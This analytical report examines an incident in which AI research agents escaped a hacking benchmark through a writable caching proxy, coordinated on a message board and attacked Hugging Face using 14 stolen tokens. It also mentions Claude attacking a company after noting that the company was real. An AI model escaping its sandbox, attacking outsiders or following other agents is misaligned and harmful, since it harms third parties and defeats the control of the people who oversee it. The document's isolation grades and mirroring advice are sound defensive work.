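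Some of OpenAI's staff knew the relevant practices. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj recommended small virtual machines for running agents' code in a talk on July 1, a week before the escape, and said that security had to come before performance. OpenAI did not require these virtual machines for all its research containers until July 20, though requiring them earlier would not have closed the route through the proxy. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received a warning that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

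But poor isolation does not explain why the agents attacked anything. Treating them as hostile code is a sound rule for designing a sandbox, but nobody wrote them to be hostile. In Irregular's tests there was no boundary to break, and Claude continued attacking a company even after writing that the company was real. The escapes in Trail of Bits' trials also suggest that known practices may protect less than they used to.

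No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). This supports OpenAI's account of what triggered the agents' behaviour, but it does not prove that impossible tasks were the cause. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, and agents working on them probably ran for longer, which gave them more time to find the board.

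The word "outlier" fits less well with the number of agents that took part. By Greenblatt's count, 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. The circumstances may have been rare, but Mowshowitz is probably right that developers should expect similar ones again.

Deleting the unsolved tasks would make the benchmark less useful, because a model that solved the other 700 would score 100% and testers could not tell whether its successor was more dangerous. Testers can instead check which tasks have a solution, let agents give up without penalty, and run the remaining ones under the strictest isolation. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task seems broken or impossible.

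Either a sealed environment or models that respected its limits would have prevented the breach, so the practical disagreement is over which of the two developers can rely on. For evaluations, they can rely on isolation, because testers can inspect and attack an environment before they use it, while nobody can yet check a model's behaviour as thoroughly. Horatau's diagnosis is therefore more useful for people who run tests. Mowshowitz's matters more for the products that follow, because customers give agents internet access and real passwords, and much more then depends on how the model behaves.

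### Why a hundredfold drop does not replace isolation

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its task. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with its production system prompt (standing instructions) and production harness (the software that connects it to its tools). In a separate trial, an automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run it checked.

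These results are encouraging but preliminary. OpenAI's report attributes them to ChatGPT's set-up in one passage and to the set-up of Codex, the company's coding agent, in another. OpenAI also designed the test after studying this incident, so it may provide little evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI did not publish the rate before the drop, so the remaining rate is unknown. Suppose 10% of runs attacked outside infrastructure under the lighter instructions used for research models. A 100-fold drop would leave 0.1%, and the chance of at least one such attack in 1,000 independent runs would still be about 63%. As a rough estimate, the same drop in July would have left seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack. Seven might still have been enough to carry it out, since a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face tokens and shared them. But a smaller group would have had less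 help from one another, so the real reduction could have been greater.

The production set-up also conflicts with the purpose of many tests. Testers switch off safeguards to learn what a model could do for someone who has got around them. That person would drop OpenAI's instructions about staying within bounds, and the classifiers would block the hacking the test is meant to measure. Testers can often switch off the classifiers and still give the model clear instructions about scope, and including those instructions has almost no downside. But they still need an environment that contains the model when it ignores them.

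### What a disconnected test loses

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that agents did not need a caching proxy and could instead ask human operators or other agents for packages, which would then appear in a read-only location. He also said that high-security tests commonly use a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction.

A diode suits package delivery, since files only need to go in. It can't handle all of the test's traffic, because commands have to reach the sandbox and results have to come back. Human approval is slow when thousands of runs are waiting, so operators should prepare the packages beforehand. Having another agent approve them would be faster but riskier, because OpenAI's agents readily adopted requests from one another.

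Even a few missing packages can spoil many tasks. Suppose a task needs 20 packages and the snapshot holds 99% of the packages that tasks request. If the gaps are random, the task will have everything it needs only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). With 99.9% coverage, that rises to 98%. Grading usually causes less trouble, since fewer than 2% of the programming tasks in Liu and colleagues' trial needed the network for grading.

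Lost realism is harder to measure. A model that cannot download the tools a human attacker would use may look less dangerous than it is. But open internet access can inflate scores, because models find the answers online. Since both restricted and open access can distort the score, testers should report what the model could reach alongside it.

Many tests that seem to need the internet can use a local substitute.

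| What the agent has to do | Offline substitute | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Install software | A frozen snapshot of packages | Packages that nobody foresaw |
| Research a question on the web | Stored copies of pages and search results | Recent pages and unexpected searches |
| Post, buy or send messages | A local copy of the service | Real users and the real site's faults |
| Attack a company | A simulated network | The size and untidiness of a real one |
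| Call an outside AI model or database | A local stand-in | Answers that the stand-in cannot give |

In the task with the social media post, the agent broke into the machine behind the site, but the site was a local substitute, so no outside company was a victim. Offline tests can also measure whether a model respects outsiders, as Anthropic's replica of a misconfigured exercise did.

Some tests do need a live connection, such as those that check whether an assistant can book a trip on real websites. They rarely need a model with its safeguards against hacking switched off, because they measure how well a finished product works. A capable model can therefore have either a live connection or reduced safeguards, but it should not have both, although AISI's July exercise combined them.

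Isolation also slows research because it requires preparation and extra machines. OpenAI says its earlier controls "balanced security and utility", since some workloads needed packages or a browser. But their failure slowed research too. OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. ExploitGym was still disabled when OpenAI published its August report. The company gives no figure for the cost of these delays.

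### Grading isolation by capability and safeguards

The right amount of isolation depends on what an escape would cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that sealing off a test costs an extra $50,000 and an escape costs $50 million in lost research, investigations and damage to others. Sealing the test is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an escape by more than 0.1 percentage points. After OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, the agents escaped in about a day. A developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little, because much of the harm falls on outsiders.

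Published security levels offer only partial guidance. In 2024 the American research institute RAND set out five levels for protecting model weights, ranging from defences against amateurs to defences against the most capable states. These levels rank how well a developer prevents theft, but an evaluation environment must also contain the agent being tested. OpenAI applies stronger controls to "high-risk" workloads but doesn't say publicly how it decides which workloads qualify.

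For evaluations, three grades would probably be enough.

| Grade | Environment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | A small virtual machine and a proxy that allows downloads from a few approved sites | Someone has to maintain the list, and a flaw in the proxy can still let an agent out |
| Offline | A small virtual machine with frozen files and local services, connected only to the controlling program | Staff have to prepare the files, and some tasks fail |
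| Sealed | The offline grade, with the controlling program and the model's own servers also cut off from the internet | The test needs dedicated hardware, and every change takes longer |

The grade should rise with the model's abilities and with the number of safeguards that testers remove.

| What the model can do | All production safeguards on | Hacking classifiers off | Classifiers, production instructions and automatic review off |
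|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot exploit known flaws | Filtered | Filtered | Offline |
| Can exploit known flaws | Filtered | Offline | Offline |
| Can find and exploit unknown flaws | Offline, or filtered if the test needs live pages | Sealed | Sealed |

OpenAI's July tests belonged in the bottom right-hand corner, but their isolation was weaker than the filtered grade because agents could also write to the proxy.

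Testers have to choose the level of isolation before they know what the model can do, because the evaluation is how they find out. They should assume that a new model is one row more capable than its predecessor until the results show otherwise. They should also use the next grade up for tasks with no known solution and for models trained to persist or to work in groups. It is much better to relax the rules after a test than to discover during it that they were too weak.

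Small developers may not be able to afford a sealed environment. They could rent one from an outside evaluator, but Irregular's incidents show that they would still have to check it. Otherwise they can leave the safeguards on and accept a less complete measurement.

### Dependence on one hub

Isolating a company's own systems does not remove its dependence on outside suppliers of models. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and that more than 200,000 companies use the platform. An intruder who altered popular models there could reach many of these companies at once.

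Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced on September 3 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. As of December 4, the companies still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive said that recent changes in Nvidia's leadership had not derailed the plan.

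According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Nvidia has promised to keep the hub open to all model builders and not to require its own chips, which addresses competition. Huang also says Nvidia can help improve the hub's reliability and safety, but he makes no specific commitment to isolate the machines that open users' files.

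A richer owner could pay for that work. But the same company would then run the hub and write the software that gives many containers access to graphics processors. Wiz found a critical flaw in that software. One company's mistakes could affect more of the path between a model's publisher and its users.

A hub's owner also decides what stays available. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safety restrictions removed. In early October it took down one that the model's creator had marketed for hacking, but left similar ones up without explaining the difference. A tester who uses such a model for comparison could find that it has been removed.

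A company can reduce this dependence with a private mirror, its own store of selected files from the hub. Evaluations then don't need to contact the hub, and production can continue if the hub fails or removes a model. If someone replaces a file on the hub with a malicious one, the new file doesn't reach the company automatically. But a mirror protects only the company that uses it, so it would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face once they were on the internet.

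Storage costs are manageable if the company is selective about what it stores. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so 20 versions need 40 terabytes. Upkeep is harder, because someone has to check regularly for withdrawn files and security fixes, and remove or replace the affected copies. For example, when Hugging Face disabled the 13 repositories of November's credential thief, any private copies would have remained.

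Every mirror also gives intruders another store to attack, and a small company may protect its copy less well than Hugging Face protects the original. If the mirror fetches missing files on request, it becomes a live proxy again, with the weakness that let OpenAI's agents out.

Mirroring makes sense for the models that production depends on and the files needed for offline or sealed tests. For everything else, a company can download from the hub and check each file against a pinned digest. This protects against altered files without the work of maintaining copies, but does not help when the hub is unavailable.
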